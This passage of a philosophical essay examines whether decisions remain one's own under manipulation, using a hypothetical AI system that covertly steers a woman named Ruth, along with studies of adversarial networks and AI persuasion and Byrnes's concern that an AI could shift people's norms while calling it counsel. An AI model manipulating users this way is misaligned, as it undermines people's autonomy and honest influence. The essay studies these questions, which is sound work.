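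If the fifth letter reaches Ruth at random, nothing adjusts to the cousin's call. The letter leads to a signature only when she is in a certain mood, whereas her decision to sign leads to one in most moods. Deery and Nahmias would presumably call her the source, which places both the proximate and the ultimate cause in her. Their account agrees with the reader who objected to Nesov, and it gives him a reason to stop at the system's aim, because of all the causes of the signature, that aim would have led to it in the widest range of circumstances.

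### The same change with nobody behind it

On this account, Ruth's decision is taken away from her because there is a controller who can adjust. We can test this by removing the controller and leaving everything else the same. The account does well in the case of the letters. If a mistake at the sorting office brings Ruth the fifth letter, few people will say that the mistake took the decision away from her, since people often read things by accident and act on them.

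The test works less well for changes like the one the system made to Ruth's values overnight. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as kind as Sweet Sally was. While Natalie sleeps, a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her much as the psychologists changed Sally. She wakes, deliberates, and kills her neighbour. Anyone who excuses Sally will be inclined to excuse Natalie, but Natalie's story has no manipulator who could be the source of the killing. The storm doesn't adjust to circumstances, and a slightly different storm might have left her with only a headache. If she isn't responsible, something other than a controller must explain why, and the same explanation would probably apply to Sally.

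Deery and Nahmias would take the hard line. They say that the changed person can be the source of the action and responsible for it if a manipulator can't ensure the result, or if there is no manipulator. Religious converts offer some support for this view. De Marco and Cyr mention that some converts and new parents report radical changes in themselves that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and people still usually treat a convert's decisions as the convert's own. But a conversion normally happens while the person is awake and can think about it, whereas Natalie's storm took one night.

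Tierney and Glick complain that defenders of the manipulation argument have long been quick to replace the manipulator with a machine that arises spontaneously or a force field. If Deery and Nahmias must change their answer each time, their account seems no more systematic than other soft-line replies. It also oddly implies that Ruth would still own her decision if a storm altered her brain, but not if the system made the same alteration.

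Tierney and Glick's main objection is that the two conditions, which they call reliability and stability, can favor different causes. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin could choose a different method or day, so her decision can vary in more ways that predict the killing. That makes it the more reliable cause. The boss's decision is the more stable cause, because the hired assassin would still try in the rain or with a cold, and the boss could hire another if she failed. Deery and Nahmias don't say which condition matters more.

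The conflict could undermine even the easy case of the random letter. The letter can vary in ten ways, while Ruth's decision, as described so far, can vary in only two. The letter therefore looks like the more reliable cause, even though her decision is more stable. A more detailed description of her decision, including the day and the witness, would give it more possible variations than the letter. It would be surprising if whether Ruth owns her decision depended on how much detail someone uses to describe it.

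Tierney and Glick consider several repairs. If a source must rank first on both conditions, neither the boss nor the assassin is a source, and nobody is responsible for the murder. If ranking first on either is enough, Manny becomes a source of his theft, which removes the difference between him and Danny. If stability alone decides which cause is the source, a pothole could be the source of a crash, which would excuse the distracted driver who hit it.

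A last repair is to treat being the source of an action as a matter of degree. The boss can then be more of a source than the assassin while both remain responsible, which seems sensible. But Manny's decision is related to his theft exactly as Danny's is to his, so the two men are sources to the same degree, even though Diana is a greater source than Manny.

Deery and Nahmias can't easily accept this, because it gives up the difference they set out to find. Someone who agrees with Nesov could welcome it, because it supports his claim that people don't automatically lose influence when something else gains it. In the version with degrees, Ruth would be as much a source of her signature after the system's letter as after a random one. The system would still be a larger source than she is, and a person can reasonably mind that even if her own share hasn't shrunk.

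### Steering people in experiments

Diana never fails, but only by stipulation. In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism doesn't make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws of nature like ours. If they are right, it matters how well real controllers do.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a small working version of the reader's three abilities. They first trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game until it could predict the players' next moves. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against that network many thousands of times and rewarding it when the simulated player did what the adversary was meant to make it do. Finally, they tested the adversary on people recruited online.

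In one game, people repeatedly chose between a left square and a right square, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary tried to make people prefer one square, the target. Before each choice it decided which squares would pay, but it had to give each square exactly 25 rewards over the whole game. It mostly assigned the target's rewards to turns when the player was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

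The adversary never gave a false result. A player who chose a square with a reward behind it got the reward. The players were misled because they saw only what was behind the squares they chose, and the adversary had arranged which squares held rewards. Something similar happens to Ruth in her weeks of reading, when every article is true but the selection of articles misleads her.

The steering also depended on having the right model of the chooser. The adversary trained on human play got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time, while one trained on that algorithm succeeded 73% of the time. The human-trained adversary reached 76% against its own simulated humans, slightly more than against real ones. This fits the reader's argument, since a system that predicts choices less accurately will pick worse inputs for steering them.

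In a second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. Another adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, which raised the average number of errors over 350 turns from 9.5 to 11.7. People did not decide to make these errors, so the errors have little to do with whether people's decisions are their own.

In the third game, which tested trust, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make both sides' earnings equal,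 narrowed the gap between them. According to the predict-invert-select argument, this fair adversary controls its players just as the greedy one does. But many people would object to it much less.

CSIRO's press release *AI's influence on human decision making* (2021) quotes Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian science agency, as saying that the research was theoretical but its implications were "potentially quite staggering". The games were modest, and participants had no prior attachment to the square on the left, as Ruth may have to the house she has lived in for years.

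More recent experiments deal with opinions that people already hold. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI system or a human argued for one of ten positions on British policy, typically for 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, against 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

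In the last experiment the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI system by about 21p.

These systems worked differently from Dezfouli's adversary. On policy questions, Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to persuade by providing information, and the models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could provide. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

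Finding the input that works on a particular person may add less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on this. In a 2024 study, messages that an AI system had fitted to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, but a larger 2025 study found only small effects from personalisation. So the best evidence that AI systems can change people's minds comes from studies where they told everyone a great many things, and it is weaker evidence that a system could find Ruth's three letters.

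### Why failures matter and what they leave open

The reader's objection to Nesov was that the ultimate cause moves outside a person if the control "never fails", and no system in these experiments came near that. More than half of the people who began as opponents didn't end up agreeing with the AI system. A controller with that record controls the result much less than Diana does. Deery and Nahmias could say that such a controller isn't the source of what people decide, because too many ordinary differences in circumstances or character would have led to another result. In terms of the ten letters, people like Ruth and people like Tom still reach different decisions.

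The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would help Ruth little, because she has to be persuaded for only one afternoon and the foundation will still own the house when she changes her mind.

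A rate measured in one short conversation isn't a limit on what a system could do with more time. If each attempt had an independent 48% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once with about 96% of people. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who has resisted four conversations is probably harder to influence than average. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Dezfouli's adversary had a fixed budget of rewards and only a rough model of people in general. A superintelligence studying one woman for weeks would have neither restriction.

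An average also doesn't show how likely each person was to be persuaded. A rate of 48% could mean that everyone had roughly an even chance of being persuaded, or that about half were certain to agree and the rest were certain to refuse. In the second case, a system that could tell the two groups apart would know in advance exactly whom it could persuade, and its overall rate would still be 48%.

Even a perfect success rate wouldn't prove that the decision belongs to someone else. A friend who shouts that the kitchen is on fire will get Ruth out of the house every time, but she still decides to leave. Occasional failures don't make a decision the person's own, either. Suppose the system gets Ruth's signature in 70 cases out of 100. If the other 30 fail because the letter was lost in the post, they aren't evidence of how much control she had in the 70. If they fail because she checked the foundation's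 accounts and noticed something wrong, she was probably checking the accounts in the other 70 as well. An experimenter who counts only signatures would record the same result for both.

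## Advice, deference and manipulation

A friend who thinks Ruth should move might show her a roofer's estimate, remind her how lonely she was last winter, or make her feel guilty about keeping three bedrooms to herself. Nesov's first claim requires that her decision remain her own under at least some of this influence, because people make very few decisions without any. His second claim requires that under some stronger influence, she is no longer the one deciding. He therefore needs to distinguish influence that Ruth can absorb into her own thinking from influence that overrides it. The difference between advice and manipulation is an obvious candidate.

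### Giving reasons

On the simplest view, advice gives Ruth reasons to assess, while manipulation bypasses her reasoning. Subliminal messages would fit this description if they worked as people imagine, but most everyday manipulation doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans, and lists ten things he might do, such as nagging her, making her feel guilty or threatening to sulk. Tonya can think about these tactics while he uses them, so a definition that requires manipulation to bypass her reasoning would exclude them.

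A definition of manipulation that includes every non-rational influence is too broad. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may put someone off smoking without telling them anything new. A candidate who dresses up for an interview hopes to make a good impression, though one smart outfit does little to justify it. Few people would call either of these manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose instead that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits the articles that the system sent Ruth, because she didn't know that anyone had chosen them. It doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parents know what the teenager wants and how the teenager is pressuring them.

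Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, singles out Robert Noggle's definition of manipulation as the most significant. In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if someone dwells too much on a thing that matters less to the choice. This covers Iago's treatment of Othello, but parents nagged into buying a phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" therefore adds akratic choice, or acting against one's better judgement, as another kind of mistake. The parents buy the phone even though they still think it's a bad idea. A critic could answer that parents who value a quiet evening above the price of a phone haven't made a mistake.

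Noggle's account doesn't quickly settle whether the system manipulated Ruth through her reading. Everything she read was true, so any fault must lie in her attention or her feelings. If she already knew about the roof, and the articles made her dwell on it until she forgot why she loved the house, the system induced a mistake. But the same articles may have corrected a mistake if she had been ignoring the roof for ten years. To decide between these, someone has to judge how much the roof should matter to Ruth. Philosophers who favour this kind of account also disagree about whether the induced state must really be faulty or the manipulator need only think it is.

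Moti Gorin's version is easier to apply. He describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and he allows that the victim may reason perfectly well throughout. One can test for this by changing the reasons and seeing whether the influence changes too. If Ruth's roof had been sound, the surveyor who told her it was failing would have said something else, but the system would have sent her articles about stairs. The system chose articles that would get her to sign, regardless of whether they gave her a good reason to. On Gorin's account this is manipulation, even though the articles were true and she did her sums correctly.

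But this finding describes the system, not its effect on Ruth. The same articles would have affected her in the same way if delivered by mistake, and the storm changed Natalie far more than a guilt trip would have, though nobody intended it. Defining manipulation by what the influencer is doing can help us decide whom to blame, but we can't use it to measure how much of the victim's own reasoning is left, which is what Nesov needs to know.

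### The blue shoes

Another test is whether the person's choice still depends on what they want. It comes from a comment under *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a post about how an AI system might avoid manipulating people. The commenter imagines asking an AI for help choosing shoes. If he ends up with blue shoes no matter what preferences he began with, the AI has probably manipulated him. An AI that wasn't manipulating him would add to his knowledge and let his purchase depend on his preferences.

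Information theory can put a number on this dependence. Half of a shop's customers prefer blue shoes and half prefer red, and every customer buys a pair. With an ordinary seller, 90% of those who prefer blue buy blue, and so do 10% of those who prefer red. With a manipulator, everyone buys blue. The information that a purchase carries about a preference is the uncertainty about the purchase, minus the uncertainty that remains once the preference is known:

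*I* = *H*(purchase) − *H*(purchase given preference)

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. An event with probability *p* has an uncertainty of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits. The ordinary seller sells blue shoes half the time, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. When the customer's preference is known, the odds are 90 to 10 and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The purchase therefore provides about 0.53 bits of information about the preference. The manipulator's sales are certain whether or not the preference is known, so they provide 0 bits.

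| Seller | Buy blue if they prefer blue | Buy blue if they prefer red | Information about preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Manipulator | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Honest, with only blue in stock | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Perverse | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

The table includes the honest seller because of a reply to the comment. The reply's writer gave an example of "Manipulation 101" in which a seller tells customers that the shop has only blue shoes, take it or leave it. The writer chose this example because the seller could be telling the truth, and asked how anyone can distinguish manipulation from the effects of the truth. If every customer needs shoes that day, an honest seller who has only blue shoes produces exactly the same figures as the manipulator.

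Letting customers leave without buying helps a little. Suppose that 90% of those who prefer blue buy the blue shoes and 20% of those who prefer red do. Whether a customer buys then gives about 0.40 bits of information about the preference, though the colour of the shoes sold still gives none. But a seller with a storeroom full of red shoes could tell customers the same thing and get the same figures. Gorin's test would distinguish the two sellers, because the honest one would have said something else if there had been red shoes to sell.

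The perverse seller gets most people to buy the colour they like less. Their purchases carry as much information about their preferences as purchases from the ordinary seller do, because someone who knows the pattern can infer that a buyer probably prefers the other colour. So the measure detects whether a choice depends on a preference, but not whether it serves that preference.

The test's result also depends on which preferences the tester uses. After the system altered Ruth overnight, her signature perfectly matched what she wanted at breakfast. The commenter avoids this problem by using the preferences a person had to begin with, and by that standard Ruth's signature is unrelated to her preferences. But good advice can also make people's choices independent of what they originally intended. When a pharmacist announces that some tablets are contaminated, everybody stops taking them, including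 people who had firmly meant to finish the packet. Their behaviour no longer depends on that intention, but it does depend on their wish to stay well. To use the test, one must first decide which preferences an adviser may change and which the choice should still reflect.

Another reader objected that a manipulator could also interfere with a person's ability to imagine having had other preferences, so the victim would never notice anything wrong. The commenter replied that he had offered his best current way of thinking about manipulation and hadn't claimed it would withstand unlimited efforts to get around it. Someone with the shop's records could still do the calculation from outside, but Ruth signs only once, so applying the test to her requires knowing what she would have done with different preferences. The system is probably better placed to know that than she is.

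### Porridge and the cook's purpose

*Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* focuses on the influencer's purpose. Its example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 saw satellite warnings of five incoming nuclear missiles and decided not to report them. In one variation, Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. In the next, somebody gave him the porridge to bring about his decision.

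A cook has to serve Petrov something, and doesn't manipulate him merely by learning how porridge affects him. The post concludes that avoiding manipulation requires a form of indifference. An AI system may know how its actions will affect a person's decisions, but it must not take that effect into account when choosing what to do.

People sometimes defend nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) on similar grounds. A surgeon must describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and patients seem more willing to have it when they hear the survival rate. Defenders argue that because some influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't help bumping into people, but deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. This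 supports the indifference rule, because that bump differs from the others only in its purpose.

However, the rule has odd results. A cook who knows that serving eggs will lead to nuclear war, but serves them because they are cheaper than porridge, still follows the rule. One commenter gave the related example of an adult who gives a child a real weapon that looks like a water pistol. The child freely pulls the trigger, but the adult is to blame because he knew what would happen. Another commenter thought the rule forbade too much, since people pay therapists, teachers and fitness instructors to change them. The post's author agreed that steering someone to save the world was clearly good, but said that some people, including him, still value not being manipulated.

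Teaching is the hardest case for the rule. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) considers an AI system that gives people relevant information but has no stake in what they end up wanting. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designs modelled on the brain, finds this idea attractive but rejects it. He doubts that such a system could explain anything new and difficult without caring whether its listeners understood. A good explainer notices where someone is confused and tries another approach. This requires planning for a result in the listener's mind, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, it also affects what the listener wants.

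One could reply that a teacher aims at understanding, wherever that leads, while a manipulator picks the conclusion in advance. This reply relies on Gorin's test again, because the teacher would have argued for something else if the evidence had been different. It doesn't fully answer Byrnes, who also needs a version of the distinction that engineers could build into an AI system's motives.

### Threats leave reasoning alone

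In the last version of Petrov's story, a man with a gun forces him not to report the missiles. Philosophers generally call this coercion and distinguish it from both manipulation and rational persuasion (Todd 2013, *Manipulation*). Joseph Raz argues that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A gunman who wants Ruth's house gives her a strong reason to sign, and she can weigh that reason as clearly as her fear allows.

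The shoe test doesn't detect this difference. Almost everyone signs at gunpoint, so the signature is almost no evidence of how much the signer loves the house, just as it would be if the gunman had manipulated them instead.

English courts have described the victims of threats in terms close to Nesov's second claim. In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971, available on BAILII), a perjury case, the Court of Appeal held that duress is a defence if threats of death or serious injury have "overborne" the will of the accused, so that the crime was no longer a voluntary act. Taken literally, this means that a person who commits perjury under such threats does not choose to commit it.

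The House of Lords examined the idea that duress overbears a person's will in *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975). According to LawTeacher's *DPP for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (2018), members of the IRA instructed Lynch in January 1972 to drive them to a place where they murdered a policeman. Lynch's defence was that he expected them to kill him if he refused. One passage in the case deals with a driver who knows the plan and is horrified by it: "However great his reluctance, he would have intended to aid and abet." A majority of the judges held that Lynch could plead duress, but according to *Duress, commercial pressure and the modern law*, all of them rejected the overborne will as the test for duress.

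Judges in contract cases nevertheless kept asking whether people who signed under pressure had acted voluntarily. The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah criticised them in a 1982 article, "Economic Duress and the 'Overborne Will'", arguing that victims of duress know what they are doing and choose to submit, and that the reasoning in Lynch's case should also apply to contracts. If he is right, a court that sets aside a contract signed at gunpoint should do so because of the gunman's threat, while accepting that the signer made a choice.

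A passage in *Barton v Armstrong*, a 1973 Privy Council case about a business deal made after death threats, explains that having no real choice doesn't by itself cancel consent in law. The pressure must also be of a kind the law regards as illegitimate, such as fraud or duress. The law accepts advice, persuasion and ordinary commercial pressure.

So a court could give Ruth her house back even though signing in the gunman's presence was her own decision. This doesn't refute Nesov's second claim, which is mainly about people whose reasoning has been rewritten or made irrelevant. But it does mean that a signature's lack of legal force is poor evidence that the decision wasn't the signer's own.

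### Obedience

Nesov makes an exception to his first claim for people who mindlessly parrot inputs that dictate their actions. Even a cult leader's follower may not fit this exception. Suppose Ivor has joined a commune whose leader tells him where to work and whom to write to. He decided to join, he decides each morning to go on obeying, and nobody guards the gate.

By the shoe test, he looks manipulated. He plants potatoes on Monday and paints a fence on Tuesday because the leader tells him to, and he would do so whichever job he preferred. But his behaviour does depend heavily on his preference for obeying over running his own life, and he would go home if that preference changed.

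"Ivor can stop" might mean only that nobody would prevent him from leaving, or it might mean that something he could learn or experience would lead him to stop. Suppose he and another follower, Dennis, have each obeyed the same hundred orders. Ivor would leave if the leader told him to hit a child or if he saw proof that the leader was stealing. Nothing would make Dennis leave. Although both have obeyed every order so far, Ivor's own reasoning still affects what he does, so the leader hasn't overridden him. His obedience resembles a patient's trust in a doctor, except that he has probably chosen his adviser badly.

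A mother who would never abandon her child for any reason is as present as anyone, so the fact that nothing would change Dennis's loyalty is not enough to show that he is absent. If he differs from her, the difference must be in how he became so loyal or how that loyalty fits with the rest of what he cares about.

Ivor's consent doesn't settle the matter, either. In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader proposed that manipulation becomes guidance, therapy or coaching when people agree to it. Another replied that a fair number of people who hire a coach or therapist later feel manipulated by them, even leaving out cults. This reader sees agreeing to coaching as a prediction, based on an estimate of the coach, that one's future self will find the changes beneficial, and not as blanket approval of whatever the coach might do. Knowing whether Ivor is later glad he joined won't help much because,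 as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person would be glad of the brainwashing.

### Losing the skill of deciding

Honest help can also weaken a person. A commenter on *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* predicted that a superintelligence would undermine free will because people would defer to it instead of developing and keeping skills. If controlling short-term urges is a skill, for instance, people who leave that to a machine will be bad at it.

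Ruth might consult an honest AI system about her diet, her savings and her quarrels for ten years. Each time, it gives her good reasons for advice that fits what she wants, and it doesn't aim to steer her towards a particular choice. Every piece of advice passes all the tests above. But by the end, her policy for nearly every input is "ask the assistant". When the foundation's offer arrives while the assistant isn't working, she has no idea how to begin deciding whether to accept it.

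The indifference rule would make this worse. A good tutor sometimes withholds an answer so that the pupil learns to find it, which means choosing an action for its effect on how the pupil will decide in future. An AI system that strictly obeyed the rule couldn't teach Ruth this way.

Manipulation can also help a person carry out her own decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her going back. He may have done something slightly wrong, but he has probably left her freer than she would otherwise have been.

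Nesov told the commenter that he was addressing a different worry, that people would become unnecessary for arranging their own influence on the world. He appealed to hypothetical versions of a person's life, some of which contain no superintelligence to rely on. In those lives Ruth would presumably keep her skills. That may help someone work out what she would have decided, but it doesn't help the actual Ruth, who can no longer decide about her house.

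### Byrnes's doubt about the whole distinction

Byrnes suspects that nobody has found a satisfactory line between counsel and manipulation because the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a false picture of people. He starts from our habit of treating feelings as properties of things, as when someone disgusted by a nappy thinks of the disgustingness as being in the nappy. Likewise, when an animal's or a person's behaviour surprises us, we imagine an unpredictability inside them that has no further explanation. If the behaviour is surprising in detail but reliably ends in the same result, as when someone reaches for a mug and always ends up drinking coffee, we say that they want that result. People also apply this picture to themselves, imagining an inner self that wants things and starts actions without any prior cause.

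On this picture, people find out who is behind an action by tracing its causes back until they reach somebody's free will. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who lies to someone about what a button does. When the victim presses it, people trace the action back past the victim to Bob, so they say that Bob manipulated the victim. But no real self is uncaused. An empty stomach releases a hormone that makes people want food, and everything else they want has causes too. A person who keeps finding such causes will increasingly feel that the self is doing less.

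Byrnes adds that people choose between the two words partly according to whether they like what happened. They call an influence counsel or inspiration if it seems good and manipulation if it seems bad. Dale Carnegie's bestseller is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, although some of its readers presumably wanted to manipulate people.

This would explain why people feel that Ruth loses her decision when a system with an aim sends the fifth letter, but not when the sorting office sends it by mistake. If Byrnes is right, they are tracing the signature back to the nearest free will, and they go past Ruth only when they find another will behind her. But explaining the reaction doesn't show that it is mistaken. Deery and Nahmias also trace the signature to the system's aim, by comparing how causes behave when circumstances change, which doesn't require an uncaused self.

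Several readers tried to rescue the idea in a similar way. One described deception in terms of only preferences and beliefs. *A* tells *H* falsehoods or half-truths that predictably mislead *H*, and *H* then acts on the false beliefs in a way that serves *A*. This description doesn't assume any kind of free will, and Byrnes accepted that particular examples didn't need to mention it. The description works well for Bob's button, but it doesn't cover Ruth's overnight change, where the system altered her values without necessarily telling her anything false.

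Abram Demski, another writer on LessWrong, suggested asking whether the person would regard a change of mind beforehand as an improvement. People usually trust their future opinions because they expect to have learned something in the meantime, but they don't trust the opinions they will hold when drunk. Many people avoid heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, and Demski would say they don't regard this change in what they want as legitimate. He expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes found the word helpful, but it didn't give him the precise definition he wanted.

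If there is no such definition, Byrnes thinks the consequences for AI are serious. As an AI system got better at modeling people, it would have less use for the idea of an uncaused self, and so for an idea of manipulation that depends on it. He compares this to an engineer who plans routes to the moon. The moon seems to follow her as she walks home, but this illusion is harmless because she never uses it in her calculations. Similarly, a system might have a mistaken idea of manipulation and never use it when planning how to change someone's mind. If it wanted some result badly enough, it might gradually shift people's norms towards that result and describe this as helpful counsel.

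One reader thought it would be simpler, and enough, for users to tell the system not to do anything they would consider manipulative and to report doubtful cases. Another replied that a system with a slight liking for pink ponies could look for ways of winning a user over that he wouldn't call manipulation at the time, but would if someone described them to him beforehand.

A vague boundary matters less to someone judging a single case. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that manipulation has no sharp boundary and that influences resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. He could still say that reprogramming Ruth overnight is manipulation and that showing her a roofer's honest estimate isn't. The pony-loving system is more dangerous because it searches the unclear cases for an influence that works.

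Nesov can accept most of Byrnes's argument, since he already thinks of people as part of physics and doesn't rely on an uncaused self. But he can't explain Ruth's absence by saying that the system manipulated her, because relying on honest advice can weaken her ability to reason, and someone can manipulate her into signing without affecting that ability. His second claim has to rest on what happened to Ruth's own way of deciding, whatever caused it.

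## What makes a decision one's own

Ruth's mind still works after the system has changed her values. She knows what she wants, has asked herself whether it is worth wanting, and would not sign if she learned that the foundation was a fraud. Anyone who denies that her decision is her own must either find something wrong with her mind as it is now or object to how it got that way.

On a structural account, whether a person acts freely and is responsible for the action depends only on the person's mind at the time. On a historical account, it also depends on the person's past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two to weight and sunburn. Weighing an object doesn't require knowing its history, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it.

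The philosophers who developed these accounts mostly wrote about freedom and responsibility, so their verdicts don't automatically carry over to ownership.

### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory is the best-known structural account. It distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about first-order desires. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that moves a person to act the person's will, and he thinks the will is free if the person is free to have the will they want. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) gives the example of ordering coffee. If someone wants coffee, also wants tea, and wants the desire for coffee to be the one they act on, then they order coffee of their own free will.

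People can have conflicting second-order desires too, and adding a third order only moves the conflict up a level. In 1987 Frankfurt therefore required that the higher-order desire have no rival and that the person judge that further thought wouldn't change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an addict who has resigned herself to her desire for the drug. None of her other desires opposes it any longer, but she hasn't really made it her own. Frankfurt later added that a person must take an active part in forming their will and be wholehearted about it.

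Gary Watson proposed a different structure, in which a person acts freely when what moves them agrees with what they judge to be valuable. David Velleman asked why a person's judgements of value should represent the person any better than their desires do. The same question applies to any part of the mind that a structural theorist picks.

Ruth passes all of these tests. She wants to give the house away, wants to act on that desire, thinks the gift worthwhile and has no reservations. If the system had left her with some of her old attachment to the house, she might have been torn, and Frankfurt could have said that she wasn't wholehearted. So his account gives her a stronger claim to own the decision the more thoroughly the system changes her.

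### How the wish got there

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory starts from whether the mechanism that actually produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation, is responsive to reasons. Through that mechanism, the person must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and in at least some situation a good reason to act differently would lead them to do so. Ruth's deliberation meets this requirement if news of a fraud would stop her from signing. A person who would sign whatever the news was would fail it. Nesov similarly excludes people who mindlessly parrot their inputs.

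Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the person's own. People make it theirs by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. A child learns that her choices have effects and comes to accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. These beliefs must be based on suitable evidence. Once she holds them about her ordinary way of making decisions, she doesn't have to take responsibility for it again each time she uses it.

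Ruth took responsibility for her way of deciding long ago, but not for one based on values installed overnight, so Fischer and Ravizza have grounds for denying that the new one is hers. The system could also install the belief that she is answerable for it, but that belief wouldn't rest on the right evidence. If she learned what had happened and then came to accept her new outlook, her later decisions might be her own, even though the one at breakfast was not. The theory is less clear about whether her way of deciding has really changed, because she still deliberates as she always did, only with different values.

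Alfred Mele's condition concerns bypassing more directly. It rules out certain kinds of past without requiring any particular kind. Roughly, a person isn't responsible for acting on a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, she can't practically get rid of it, and she didn't arrange the bypassing herself. Because of the last part, someone who pays a hypnotist to remove her taste for cigarettes can still be responsible for not smoking.

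The past also matters in Michael Bratman's theory of planning, because he identifies a person largely with the policies and plans that tie her life together over time. If Ruth had bought paint for the back bedroom and promised a niece the room for the summer, being made indifferent to both overnight would have broken some of those ties.

Mele illustrates the purpose of these conditions with two killers, Chuck and Sweet Sally. As a boy, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but had mixed feelings about it. He deliberately rid himself of his reservations, and later stalked and killed a homeless man. The psychologists copied Chuck's values into Sally. On the afternoon she kills her neighbour, her values are much like his, and De Marco and Cyr add that the two may be equally able to recognise and respond to reasons. If only a person's state of mind at the time of acting matters, Chuck and Sally should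 be judged the same way. Frankfurt accepts this. He wrote in 2002 that a manipulator may succeed in giving someone a new character, and that the person is then morally responsible for the choices it leads to.

Fischer, Ravizza and Mele can distinguish Chuck from Sally, since he worked on his own character and she had no say in hers. Some philosophers would excuse Sally without mentioning her past, because they hold that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which she lost overnight. Mele tests this view by reversing the case. The psychologists give Chuck the kind values that Sally used to have, and he spends the next day doing good deeds. The view implies that he deserves praise, which some of its defenders accept, but many people would give him no credit. Ruth's case is more like Chuck's in this reversed version than like Sally's, because signing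 away a house harms nobody else and the question is whether the decision to give it is her own.

Cyr defends Frankfurt with a science-fiction story by Greg Egan. Its narrator, Mark, has brain damage that leaves him unable to feel pleasure, and a doctor repairs it with an artificial network built from records of 4,000 dead men. At first he likes everything. He then learns to adjust his tastes, and uses this ability to fall in love with a bookshop customer called Julia. He worries that he hasn't really chosen her, but later reflects that everyone builds a life out of what parents and ancestors left them. Cyr uses the story to argue more generally that nobody controls the character they start out with, so if people ever become free, they must at some point act freely from a character they had no control over.

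This argument is strong against anyone who says that people must have made their own characters, but weaker against Mele, who doesn't say that. A small child has few capacities for controlling her mental life, so whatever shapes her has little to bypass. Sally had an adult's capacities, and the psychologists bypassed them.

### A man designed before birth

Mele invented another case in which that difference doesn't help. Diana, the goddess who designed Manny to keep the money in the wallet, creates a man named Ernie so that he will bring about a certain event thirty years later. She again starts with a fertilised egg in a deterministic world.

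Ernie grows up like anyone else. He argues with his parents, changes his mind and takes responsibility for how he decides. Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass, and nobody has bypassed them since. De Marco and Cyr point out that theories based on bypassing therefore can't distinguish Ernie from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Many people still feel that he isn't responsible for doing what Diana created him to do.

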